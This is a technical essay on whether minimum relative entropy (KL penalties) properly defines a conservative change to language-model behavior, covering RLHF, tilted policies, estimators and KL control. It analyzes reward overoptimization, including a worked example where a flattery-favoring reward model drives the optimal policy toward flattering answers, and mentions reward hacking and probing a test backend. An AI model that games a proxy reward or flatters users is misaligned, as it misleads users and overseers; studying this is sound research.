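# Is minimum relative entropy the right definition of a conservative change to model behavior?

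## What does it mean to change a model's behavior as little as possible?

The principle of minimum relative entropy is a rule for revising a probability distribution that fails to meet some requirement. The revised distribution is the one with the smallest relative entropy from the original, out of all those that meet the requirement. Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it into statistics in 1951. AI developers now use it as a standard measure of how much training has changed a model. They often use it to limit that change as well, by rewarding the model for better answers and subtracting a penalty that grows with the relative entropy between the new version and the old one.

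The rule fits language models because a language model is a probability distribution. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a marker for the end of the response. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the whole response. In reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, a policy is the probability distribution from which a model draws its responses or actions, given a prompt or situation. The reference policy is the policy from which developers measure change. It is usually the model just before the training or steering in question, but it can also be a checkpoint from earlier in the same training, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from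 Human Feedback* (2026).

People who alter a trained model usually want to change one thing and leave the rest as it was. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) examines ten edits that should alter only the facts they target, and a procedure that should make a model forget Harry Potter and nothing else. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, give the example of a model that must write only about sports and must mention a female character in half of its texts. Many models would meet that requirement, including one that only alternates between two fixed sentences about football, one with a male striker and one with a female striker. Requiring the model to change as little as possible is meant to exclude such a result, but the requirement is undefined until we choose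 how to measure the change.

### Relative entropy

For two distributions P and Q over responses y, the relative entropy is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)],

which is the average of log(P/Q) over responses drawn from P. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

Suppose a shop's support chatbot has two possible replies to a prompt, one formal and one casual. The reference policy gives the formal reply 90% of the time and the casual reply 10%. After training, the new policy gives each reply half the time. The density ratio, meaning the new policy's probability of a response divided by the reference policy's, is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for the formal reply and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the casual one. The natural logarithms of these ratios are −0.59 and 1.61. The new policy gives the two replies equally often, so the average is half of −0.59 plus half of 1.61, or 0.51.

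Relative entropy is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the chatbot has moved 0.51 nats, or 0.74 bits. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, suggest a way to interpret this figure. An observer sees a reply and wonders which of the two policies wrote it. If the new policy did, the relative entropy is how much evidence for the new policy the observer can expect to get. A casual reply multiplies the odds in favor of the new policy by 5, and a formal one multiplies them by 0.56. The geometric mean of these factors is 1.67, and its natural logarithm is 0.51.

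Swapping the two policies gives a different number. The usual training penalty, D(new‖reference), is called the reverse direction. The forward direction, D(reference‖new), weights the same comparison by how often the *reference* policy gives each reply, and equals 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 ≈ 0.37 nats. If the new policy instead gives the casual reply every time, the reverse divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats, but the forward divergence is infinite because the reference policy often gives a reply that the new policy never gives. As Lambert explains, the reverse direction penalizes a new policy for putting weight where the reference had little, and the forward direction penalizes it for withdrawing weight from what the reference did often. The relative entropy between two policies therefore depends on which direction someone picks, and the choice has practical consequences. For the same reason,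 relative entropy is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although practitioners often speak of "KL distance".

Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and here a property called the chain rule does most of the work. The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. It follows that the relative entropy between two policies over whole responses equals the expected sum, over the tokens of a response, of the relative entropies between their next-token distributions:

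D(P‖Q) = E [ Σₜ D( P(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ],

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from P. Cohen and colleagues use the same identity for an agent that acts over a long lifetime: the total is the expected sum over its individual steps.

Relative entropy measures how detectable a change is, without accounting for how much the change matters. By the chain rule, it adds up over the tokens of a response, so an important change to one word can score lower than a faint change in style throughout. Suppose a new policy changes only the first word of its answers, from 90% "Yes" and 10% "No" to an even split, and then continues after either word exactly as the reference would. The whole response differs from the reference by 0.51 nats, however long it is and however important the first word is. A faint shift in style that adds 0.01 nats at every token comes to 10 nats over a thousand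 tokens.

Nobody can compute the total exactly for a modern language model, since the sum runs over infinitely many possible texts. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the usual estimate, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio over responses sampled from the new policy. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative, although the true value never is. The paper proposes sampling responses in the same way but computing the next-token relative entropy exactly at each position and adding up the results, as the chain rule permits. The new estimate is also right on average, and the paper proves that its variance is never larger than that of the usual estimate.

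Developers then average the result over a collection of prompts. A reported change of 10 nats therefore applies only to those prompts, and the model may have changed much more or much less on others.

### How the idea entered machine learning

An early version of the idea appeared in speech recognition, in *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2013). Yu, Yao and colleagues wanted to adapt a large network with very little new data, so they added a relative entropy term that kept its output distribution over units of sound close to the unadapted network's. They described this as adapting the model conservatively.

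The phrase "conservative fine-tuning" comes from the subtitle of *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), a paper on generating music and molecules. The researchers began with a network trained on real music to predict the next note of a melody. Its tunes wandered without a theme and tended to repeat notes. Rules of music theory could serve as a reward, but they capture only part of what makes a melody good, and a network that maximized that reward alone would lose what it had learned from real music. So the researchers froze a copy of the network as the reference policy and trained a second copy to maximize the reward minus the relative entropy D(new‖reference). They wanted to tune some properties of the model "without interfering with the original probability distribution". Listeners rated the new melodies as more pleasing than the original network's, and the same method raised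 the share of valid molecules in the chemical task.

The mathematics came from KL control, a branch of optimal control theory. One of the methods that Jaques and colleagues built on measured change from the policy at the previous training step. This keeps each step small but does not limit how far the policy can move over many steps. Measuring change from a frozen reference policy penalizes the total change.

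Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the penalty to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). The chatbots learned from users' recorded reactions, such as the sentiment of a reply or the length of a conversation. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues then used the penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), for what is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a text, trained a reward model to predict the choices, and trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to score well with the reward model. When the reward model was trained on 5,000 of these choices, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time.

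Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, equal to β times the relative entropy, where β sets how heavily change counts against reward. They found that runs with the same β could end at quite different relative entropies. In some experiments they therefore set a target relative entropy and adjusted β by up to 2% per step until the policy settled there. This is close to a KL budget, which caps the relative entropy at a fixed number of nats. For continuations of 24 tokens, they aimed at 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. Ten nats is only about 0.4 per token, but it means that the geometric mean of the density ratio over the whole continuation was about 22,000.

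### Four meanings of "conservative"

Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the penalty "has several purposes". It preserves variety, keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid, and keeps the text coherent and on topic, which the human judges had not been asked to check. One formula won't necessarily serve all these purposes well. Across the literature, "conservatism" refers to at least four different goals.

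**(1) The change includes only what the requirement demands.** If the shop wants half of its chatbot's replies to be casual, the casual replies should be as varied as they were before, and the advice in them should not shift. Khalifa and colleagues state this aim directly as finding, among all policies that satisfy the requirement, the one with the least relative entropy from the original. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a policy that maximizes reward alone puts all of its probability on the single best-scoring text, or on a few texts that tie. Someone who wants inoffensive text, for example, still wants more than one inoffensive sentence. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would be bad even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

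**(2) Harmful acts that the reference almost never takes stay rare.** Suppose the original chatbot reveals a stranger's address once in ten million conversations. The shop can tolerate considerable drift in tone, but not a rise in that rate to one in a thousand. Cohen and colleagues sum up this use of the penalty as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do", and describe the hope that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference policy will remain very unlikely. For this purpose, the reference need not be good in general, as long as it avoids the particular disasters people are worried about. The shop needs to limit how often certain events happen, and overall similarity to the old policy is useful only to the extent that it does this.

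**(3) The model stays where the proxy reward can be trusted.** The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes; the true reward is what the designers actually want. A reward model is trained on a limited range of texts, so its scores for very different texts are unreliable. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives this as one of two reasons for the penalty, along with preserving variety. Staying close to the reference is only one way to keep the proxy reward trustworthy. Ziegler and colleagues also tried collecting human judgments on the new policy's outputs during training and using them to retrain the reward model. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's outputs. If the reward model is kept up to date with such judgments,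 the policy can move far from the reference and still be conservative in this sense.

**(4) Behavior that nobody meant to change stays as it was.** An owner who trains a model to write better summaries expects it to translate and do arithmetic as before. This differs from (1) because the smallest change that meets a requirement may still be large, and it may affect prompts the requirement doesn't cover. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) recounts two cases from earlier work in which training on insecure code made models broadly misaligned on prompts unrelated to code, and training on outdated bird names made models adopt a nineteenth-century manner more generally. A penalty computed only on the training prompts doesn't measure changes on other prompts, but there is evidence that it still helps. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that relative entropy measured on the new task predicts how much of its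 old ability a model loses, though this is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the definition.

These differences matter when developers decide whether to keep the penalty. Lambert writes that most implementations of RLHF in 2026 still use one. Practice is divided in the newer training of reasoning models, where a program can often check whether an answer is correct. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent methods omit the penalty to allow larger shifts, while other researchers find that a well-designed one improves both reasoning and stability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. When a reliable checker has replaced the reward model, a developer who wanted the penalty only for (3) loses little by dropping it, but one who relied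 on it for (2) or (4) may lose a lot, and the loss will not show in mathematics scores. Relative entropy therefore has to be tested separately against each of the four, since passing one test is not evidence that it will pass another.

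## Which policy does a relative entropy penalty select?

Subtracting β times the relative entropy from the reward gives a mathematical problem with an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, let Q be the reference policy, P any candidate for the new policy, and r(y) the reward for response y. Training tries to make

J(P) = Σ P(y) r(y) − β Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

as large as possible. The best choice is the tilted policy, which is the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β):

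P\*(y) = Q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

### Derivation

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that needs no calculus. Taking logarithms in the definition of P\* and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log [P\*(y) / Q(y)] + β log Z.

Now put this expression for r(y) into J(P). The terms in log Q(y) cancel, which leaves

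J(P) = β log Z − β D(P‖P\*).

The first term does not depend on P. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when P and P\* are the same. The tilted policy is therefore the unique optimum. The proof requires Z to be finite, and an upper limit on the reward guarantees this.

Every other policy P scores lower than P\* on the penalized objective by exactly β D(P‖P\*). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also states this identity. So if a network cannot represent P\* exactly, its best policy is the one with the smallest D(P‖P\*) among those it can represent. Dymetman recommends thinking of penalized training as an attempt to match a target distribution.

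*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimal policy by calculus. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must not improve the objective. This requires r(y) − β log [P(y)/Q(y)] to be the same for every response. The log density ratio therefore rises by one nat for every β of reward, which makes the ratio itself exponential in the reward. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a training loss, which it calls Kimi, that enforces this condition directly. The loss squares the difference between the scaled log density ratio and the baseline-subtracted reward, but it measures the ratio from the current policy instead of a frozen reference.

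For any two responses a and b, the constant Z drops out:

P\*(a) / P\*(b) = [Q(a) / Q(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β).

Responses with equal rewards keep their old proportions, as the first meaning of "conservative" requires. But the exponential factor depends only on the reward gap and β, so it is just as large for a response that the reference almost never gives as for a common one. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if the proxy reward ranks the worse of two equally likely images higher, the tilted policy will produce the worse one more often than the better one.

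### An example with three answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what it thinks of a business plan. The reference policy gives a helpful answer with probability 0.60, a dull one with probability 0.39 and a flattering one with probability 0.01. The reward model scores these answers 1, 0 and 3, because the people whose choices trained it tended to favor flattery. At β = 1 the weights are 0.60 × e ≈ 1.63, 0.39 and 0.01 × e³ ≈ 0.20. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.22, gives the second row of the table.

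| Policy | Helpful | Dull | Flattering | Average proxy reward | Relative entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 0.21 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 1.87 | 1.55 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.98 | 2.96 | 4.4 |

As β falls, the probability of the helpful answer first rises and then collapses. A response gains probability while its reward is above the policy's average reward, and loses it once the average is higher. The average starts at 0.63, so the helpful answer, with a reward of 1, gains at first, mainly from the dull one. The average reaches 1 at β ≈ 1.01, and at lower β the helpful answer loses probability. Flattery overtakes it at β ≈ 0.49.

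If the designers wanted helpful answers, this is overoptimization, because the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Every row is the exact optimum for its β, so the cause is not a failure of optimization. The relative entropy does not look high either. Nearly half of the answers are flattery at 1.55 nats, and Ziegler and colleagues set targets several times higher.

### Penalties, budgets and requirements

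A developer can also cap the change, for example by maximizing the average reward among policies within 1.55 nats of the reference. The solution is again the β = 0.5 row. If another policy within the cap had a higher average reward, it would also have a higher value of reward minus 0.5 times relative entropy, but the β = 0.5 policy already maximizes that value. The same argument works for any β. As β falls toward zero, the relative entropy of the tilted policy rises from 0 toward log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, which is the relative entropy of a policy that always flatters. Each cap between 0 and 4.6 nats therefore corresponds to one value of β, and a cap above 4.6 nats has no effect. *FERPO* (2026) derives the link in the other direction, by attaching a multiplier to the cap. Without that method's additional entropy term, its optimum is the tilted policy, with the multiplier in place of β.

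The principle of minimum relative entropy, as stated in the previous section, selects a policy from the same family. Among policies with an average reward of at least 1.87, the one with the least relative entropy is again the policy in the β = 0.5 row.

Doubling every reward has the same effect on the solution under a penalty as halving β, but it doesn't change the solution under a budget. With many prompts, a single β or a budget for the average over prompts lets the model change much more on some prompts than on others. Only a separate budget for each prompt prevents this.

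Developers can keep relative entropy near a budget by adjusting β during training, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The method in *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) doubles β when the measured relative entropy rises to 1.5 times the target and halves β when it falls to the target divided by 1.5. The target is 0.02 nats and applies to the change since the previous policy. When developers repeatedly reset the reference to the latest policy, the tilts multiply, so k rounds at β have the same exact optimum as one round at β/k. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets did better than using a lower β from the start.

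### Yes/no rewards

Programs that check mathematics or code often give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The tilt then multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β) and leaves the relative probabilities of the passing responses unchanged. If the reference policy passes half the time, the tilted policy passes 88% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.3% at β = 0.2.

As β goes to zero, the policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on passing, which is the distribution one would get by sampling from the reference and discarding every failure. Dymetman proves that this policy has the smallest relative entropy from the reference of all policies that always pass. That relative entropy is log(1/A) nats, where A is the reference's pass rate. If a checker in the three-answer example rejected flattery and accepted the other two answers, the limit would be 0.606 helpful and 0.394 dull, with a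 relative entropy of only 0.01 nats. For this kind of requirement, minimum relative entropy gives the result that most people would call conservative.

A vanishing penalty has a different effect from no penalty. At β = 0, every policy that always passes gets the same score, including one that always repeats a single correct answer, so the objective does not favor the conditioned policy. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds in a theoretical model of training that, without the penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. Even with a penalty, a real network may not reach the conditioned policy. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of variety both with the usual penalty and without one.

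For any β above zero, some failures remain at the optimum. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats these failures as a defect of penalties on the whole policy. It proposes a penalty that separates the total probability of correct responses from the proportions among them.

### The tilted policy as a Bayesian update

The tilted policy has the same form as a posterior under Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by a likelihood and normalizes the result. Korbak and colleagues interpret the policy as a posterior, with the reference policy as the prior over texts and the reward as the log-likelihood that a text is satisfactory. For example, suppose r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that text y is inoffensive. At β = 1, the tilted policy is then exactly the reference policy's distribution over texts, conditioned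 on the text being inoffensive.

On this reading, the penalized objective is a lower bound on the log-probability that a text from the reference is satisfactory. Raising this bound is variational inference, which approximates a posterior with the closest distribution that a model can represent. The KL penalty then follows from Bayes' rule and needs no separate justification. Korbak and colleagues also value separating the choice of a target from its approximation, since a mistake in either can produce a disappointing model.

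This reading treats the reward as a log-probability, so the reward can't be positive. If the reward has an upper limit, subtracting a constant fixes this without changing the tilted policy. No constant is enough if the reward has no upper limit, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on Nvidia's reasoning models, notes that its reward model, trained on comparisons, has unbounded scores. The size of the rewards also matters. In the three-answer example, subtracting 3 gives −2 for the helpful answer, −3 for the dull one and 0 for the flattering one. Read as log-probabilities, these mean that the helpful answer has a 14% chance of being satisfactory, the dull one has a 5% chance, and the flattering one is certain to be. These probabilities are absurd as evidence, even though Bayes' rule is applied to them correctly.

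The value of β is another problem. Dividing the log-likelihood by β counts the evidence 1/β times. At β = 0.25, training updates the chatbot as if four independent judges had each given the reward model's verdict, when there was only one. If the reward is a log-likelihood, Bayes' rule implies β = 1, and any smaller value overstates the evidence. Developers choose β by experiment, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on such choices.

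It also treats the reference's probabilities as prior beliefs about which answers are good. A language model's probabilities largely reflect how often people write such answers, so someone could accept the update and still reject the prior.

Korbak and colleagues note that their reading does not explain a pattern observed during RLHF, in which the average reward grows roughly with the square root of the relative entropy, D. For small changes, this follows from the formula for the tilted policy, which gives a reward gain of about √(2D) times the standard deviation of the reward under the reference. Neither the formula nor Bayes' rule explains why the pattern should last for a whole training run.

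### Estimating and applying the penalty

Z, like the relative entropy, is a sum over every possible text, so the software cannot compute the tilted policy directly. Instead, it samples responses from the current policy and adjusts the network's weights in small steps to raise J. For the penalty, it needs only each sampled token's probability under the two policies.

Relative entropy has two common estimates, K1 and K3. Let s be the reference's probability of a sampled token divided by the new policy's. K1, the usual estimate, is −log s, and K3 is s − 1 − log s. Both are right on average, but K3 is never negative and usually varies less. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI used K1 for InstructGPT, an early model trained by RLHF, and DeepSeek used K3 for DeepSeekMath. DeepSeekMath also introduced GRPO, a now widespread training method that samples a group of responses to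 each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average.

An estimate that is right on average can still push the weights in the wrong direction. A change in the weights alters the density ratio of each response, and it also alters how often the policy gives that response. When developers put the estimate into the loss, the function that the software minimizes by automatic differentiation, the software accounts only for the change in the ratio. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the consequences. With K1, the remaining part averages to zero, so the supposed penalty adds noise and nothing else. With K3, it equals the gradient of the forward divergence, D(reference‖new), which leads to a different optimum:

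P(y) = β Q(y) / (λ − r(y)),

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. In the three-answer example at β = 1, this formula gives the helpful answer 0.30, the dull one 0.13 and the flattering one 0.57. Flattery gets 57% instead of the 9% that the same β gives under the intended penalty. For responses of many tokens, Tang and Munos show that the loss does not even match the forward divergence between whole responses.

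*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested the alternatives by training two open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Training was stable when K1 was subtracted from the reward, which gives the correct gradient. It was unstable with K1 in the loss and collapsed with K3 in the reward. K3 in the loss was also stable despite its bias, but subtracting K1 from the reward produced models that performed better overall, including on subjects outside the training task.

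*DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the gradient another way, by multiplying K3 by the ratio between the current policy and the slightly older one that generated the samples. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) considers K2, half the square of log s, which has the right gradient even though its average value is wrong. A published β therefore means little unless we also know which estimate the developers used and where they put it.

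### Which training recipes keep the penalty

Many recent recipes for reasoning models leave out the relative entropy penalty. The report on Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025) says that removing the penalty freed the policy to improve without making training less stable. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the same reason and adds that the removal did not lead to overoptimization. In May 2026, the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the software company JetBrains, described leaving out the penalty as the choice on which large open systems had converged. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) left it out because the frozen reference model did not fit in the memory of the two GPUs available.

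For rewards from automatic checkers, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) cites studies in which training without the penalty was faster and gave better results.

Researchers who keep the penalty often do so to stabilize training. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that adding it stopped RLHF runs from collapsing early. Together with several other techniques, it extended stable training from 350 steps to 950 with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these techniques, and leaving them out did no harm. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty can also stabilize training when the responses come from an outdated copy of the policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed under sparse rewards when the penalty was removed, in small experiments that began from untrained networks. However, that penalty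 measured change from the policy that had generated the latest samples.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses no penalty when training models to fix bugs, but sets β = 0.001 when training them to write stories, because Llama models did not train stably without it. A coefficient this small hardly restrains the final policy. At the exact optimum, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the ratio of two stories' probabilities by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The penalty's practical value must lie mostly in its effect during training, which the formula for the optimum does not describe.

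DeepSeek kept an adjustable penalty in V3.2. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained specialist models with settings close to those of its earlier work, then merged more than ten of them into one by minimizing a weighted sum of D(student‖specialist). In the merger, relative entropy draws the student toward new targets instead of holding it near its starting point. If the weights are fixed and add up to one, the exact optimum is the normalized weighted geometric mean of the specialists' distributions.

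These reports justify their choices mainly by speed, memory, stability and scores, none of which would reveal a rise in rare harmful acts. Some developers use the reward to discourage such acts. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five training runs without a KL penalty. In its tool-use tasks, a response that causes a side effect nobody requested scores at most zero, however much of the task it completes, and an attempt to reach the backend of the test environment scores −0.25. Such rules can deter an act even if it would barely change the relative entropy, but only if the developers thought to forbid it.

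## How do optimal control and activation steering use the same principle?

Optimal control theory studies how to steer a system, such as a robot arm or a car, toward a goal with the smallest total penalty. In KL control, the branch from which Jaques and colleagues took their penalty, the penalty for acting on the system is a relative entropy. Researchers have since applied its mathematics to activation steering, which adds a vector to a language model's internal activations to change its output without retraining. In both fields, relative entropy is measured from what the system does when nobody interferes.

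### Control as a change to the passive dynamics

In an ordinary control problem, an agent in state x picks one of several actions. The action determines the probabilities of the next state, and every step has a cost. The cost-to-go v(x) is the expected total cost from x onward if the agent acts optimally. By the Bellman equation, v(x) is the minimum, over all actions, of the immediate cost plus the expected v of the next state. The minimum makes the equation nonlinear, and solving it usually requires searching through the actions repeatedly.

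Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, removed the search by letting the agent choose the probabilities of the next state directly. Without control, the system follows its passive dynamics p(x′|x), often a random walk. The agent may replace them with any other distribution u(x′|x), but the total it minimizes includes the relative entropy D(u‖p) as well as q(x), the cost of being in state x. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) points out that without such a penalty, the agent would move to the lowest-cost state with certainty. The relative entropy also rules out physically impossible moves, since it is infinite when u allows a transition that p does not.

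In Todorov's simplest example, a fair coin has a cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the agent may bias it. Forcing tails has a cost of log 2, or 0.69, which is more than the fair coin's average cost of 0.5. The best bias gives heads 27% of the time, for a total cost of 0.38. This is the tilted policy from the previous section, with a reward of −1 for heads and β = 1.

For problems with many steps, Todorov changes variables from v(x) to z(x) = exp(−v(x)), the "desirability" of a state. For a given v, choosing u is the same penalized problem as before, with −v(x′) as the reward, so its solution is already known. Substituting that solution into the Bellman equation and exponentiating gives

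z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′), with optimal control u\*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) z(x′) / Σ p(x″|x) z(x″).

The minimum has disappeared, and the first equation is linear in z, so a computer can solve it for all states at once as a system of linear equations. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov's method found the lengths of shortest paths about five times faster than dynamic programming, the standard technique.

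Applying the linear equation repeatedly shows that z is the average of exp(−total state cost) over the trajectories the system would follow without control. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) reaches the same result in one step by treating a whole trajectory as a single random outcome. The total cost is then the relative entropy from the uncontrolled trajectory distribution plus the expected state costs, so the best distribution is the uncontrolled one tilted by exp(−total state cost).

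A language model fits this scheme well. The state is the text so far, and the passive dynamics are the reference policy's next-token probabilities. The desirability of an unfinished text is the average of exp(reward/β) over completions sampled from the reference policy. To produce the tilted policy over whole responses, a model must multiply each next token's reference probability by the desirability of the text it leads to, then normalize.

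This favors positions from which many continuations turn out well. In one of Todorov's examples, an agent walks on a graph toward a goal. At one point, both available routes are equally short, so the agent can follow the random walk unchanged and incur no penalty. At another, only one move leads along the shortest route, and enforcing it incurs a penalty of 0.6 nats. Todorov describes this as a preference for error tolerance. This kind of caution follows from the penalty and doesn't have to be specified separately.

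However, control theory offers little independent support for relative entropy as the right measure of change. Todorov calls it a sensible way to measure control energy, but adopts it as one of the restrictions that make the problem easy to solve. Its use in control theory therefore gives developers mainly a computational reason to choose it.

### Why Gaussian noise gives quadratic effort

Engineers usually penalize control by the square of its size, and *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2008) does the same. The system moves continuously under Gaussian noise, and the control adds to its motion. Taking the exponential of the negative cost-to-go, suitably scaled, as the new variable again makes the equation linear. The solution is an average over random paths, which physicists call a path integral.

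Quadratic control effort is a relative entropy. Suppose two Gaussian distributions have the same variance s² and means 0 and m. At a point y, the log of the ratio of the second density to the first is (2my − m²)/(2s²). The average of this over the second distribution, where y has mean m, is the relative entropy, m²/(2s²). During a short time h, a control u shifts the mean position by hu, and noise of strength σ contributes a variance of hσ². Substituting these for m and s² gives a relative entropy of hu²/(2σ²), so control effort accumulates at a rate of u²/(2σ²).

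The noise is in the denominator, so halving σ quadruples the control cost of the same push. Kappen obtains this as a condition for the method to work. The control cost must be low in noisy directions and high in quiet ones, and control must be forbidden where there is no noise. This is a strange measure of physical effort, because pushing a boat sideways takes no more fuel on a calm day than on a rough one. But an observer would notice the push more easily on the calm day, and relative entropy measures how detectable a change is. Todorov lists the coupling between noise and control cost as a limitation of the framework that larger state costs can only partly offset.

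Within these limits, the agent adjusts sensibly to randomness. Kappen illustrates this with a drunken spider that can walk home over a narrow bridge across a lake or around the shore. A sober spider should take the bridge because it is shorter, but a drunk one sways at random and would probably fall in, so it should go around. While it is still far from the lake, it should wait to choose a direction, since its swaying may undo any early effort to go left or right.

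The spider can carry out this plan because tilting a Gaussian density, that is, multiplying it by exp(cy), shifts its mean by cσ² and leaves its variance unchanged. Over a very short step, the ideal trajectory distribution therefore differs from the uncontrolled one only by a shift in the mean, which the control can produce without changing the noise.

### When an agent tilts its luck

Other kinds of chance do not have this property. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 2 and a lottery that gives 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, for an average reward of 1. The reference policy chooses each option half the time, and β = 1.

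If we reweight whole trajectories, as Kappen and colleagues do, the certain reward gets a weight of 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.7, a winning lottery ticket gets 0.05 × e¹⁰ ≈ 1,101, and a losing ticket gets 0.45. The lottery then has 99.7% of the total weight, almost all of it from winning. If we penalize only changes to the agent's choice probabilities, we use each option's average reward, so the weights are 0.5 × e² for the certain reward and 0.5 × e for the lottery. The agent then picks the lottery 27% of the time.

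| Method | Chooses the lottery | Average reward actually received |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 1.50 |
| Tilting whole trajectories | 99.7% | 1.00 |
| Penalizing only the choice | 27% | 1.73 |

An agent that adopts the choice probabilities of the tilted trajectories does worse than the reference policy it started with. The tilted distribution changes the lottery's odds as well as the agent's choice, so that the lottery pays out 99.96% of the time, but the agent can change only its choice. By the chain rule, the tilted distribution's relative entropy of 2.96 nats from the reference is the sum of 0.67 nats for the changed choice and 2.29 nats for the changed odds.

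Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the fault to one term of the Bellman equation. Tilting trajectories makes an action's value equal to its immediate reward plus log E[exp(V)], where V is the value of the next state. The exponential lets one very good outcome dominate the average, so the lottery is worth 7.7 instead of 1. Levine observes that the resulting agent seeks risk because it acts as if it could influence the dynamics somewhat and so avoid unlikely disasters.

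The second effect is more worrying for safety. If the lottery instead paid 3 with 99% probability and −1,000 with 1% probability, its average reward would be about −7, yet an agent with tilted trajectories would choose it 73% of the time over a certain reward of 2. Making the loss a million times larger would not lower that figure, because exp(−1,000) is already practically zero. If only the choice were penalized, the agent would choose the lottery about once in 8,000 times.

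Levine fixes this by requiring the new trajectory distribution to use the world's true transition probabilities, so that only the policy can change. The log E[exp(V)] term then becomes the ordinary average E[V], and the relative entropy covers only the agent's actions. Levine uses a uniform reference policy, which makes the penalty equivalent to a bonus for random behavior, but notes that any other reference policy can be included in the reward. The result still approximates the tilted trajectory distribution, but is restricted to distributions that an agent could produce in the real world.

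*Path integral control in the complex plane* (Villanueva, 2026), a paper on the control of quantum systems, gives a more general form of the condition for needing the repair, which is that no control can produce the tilted trajectory distribution P\* exactly. As with a network that cannot represent the tilted policy, the best control is then the one whose trajectory distribution Pᵘ has the smallest D(Pᵘ‖P\*). Because finding that control can be hard, Villanueva minimizes D(P\*‖Pᵘ) instead and warns that the two answers generally differ when no control can produce P\*. In the lottery, minimizing D(Pᵘ‖P\*) gives a policy that enters 27% of the time, while minimizing D(P\*‖Pᵘ) gives one that enters 99.7% of the time.

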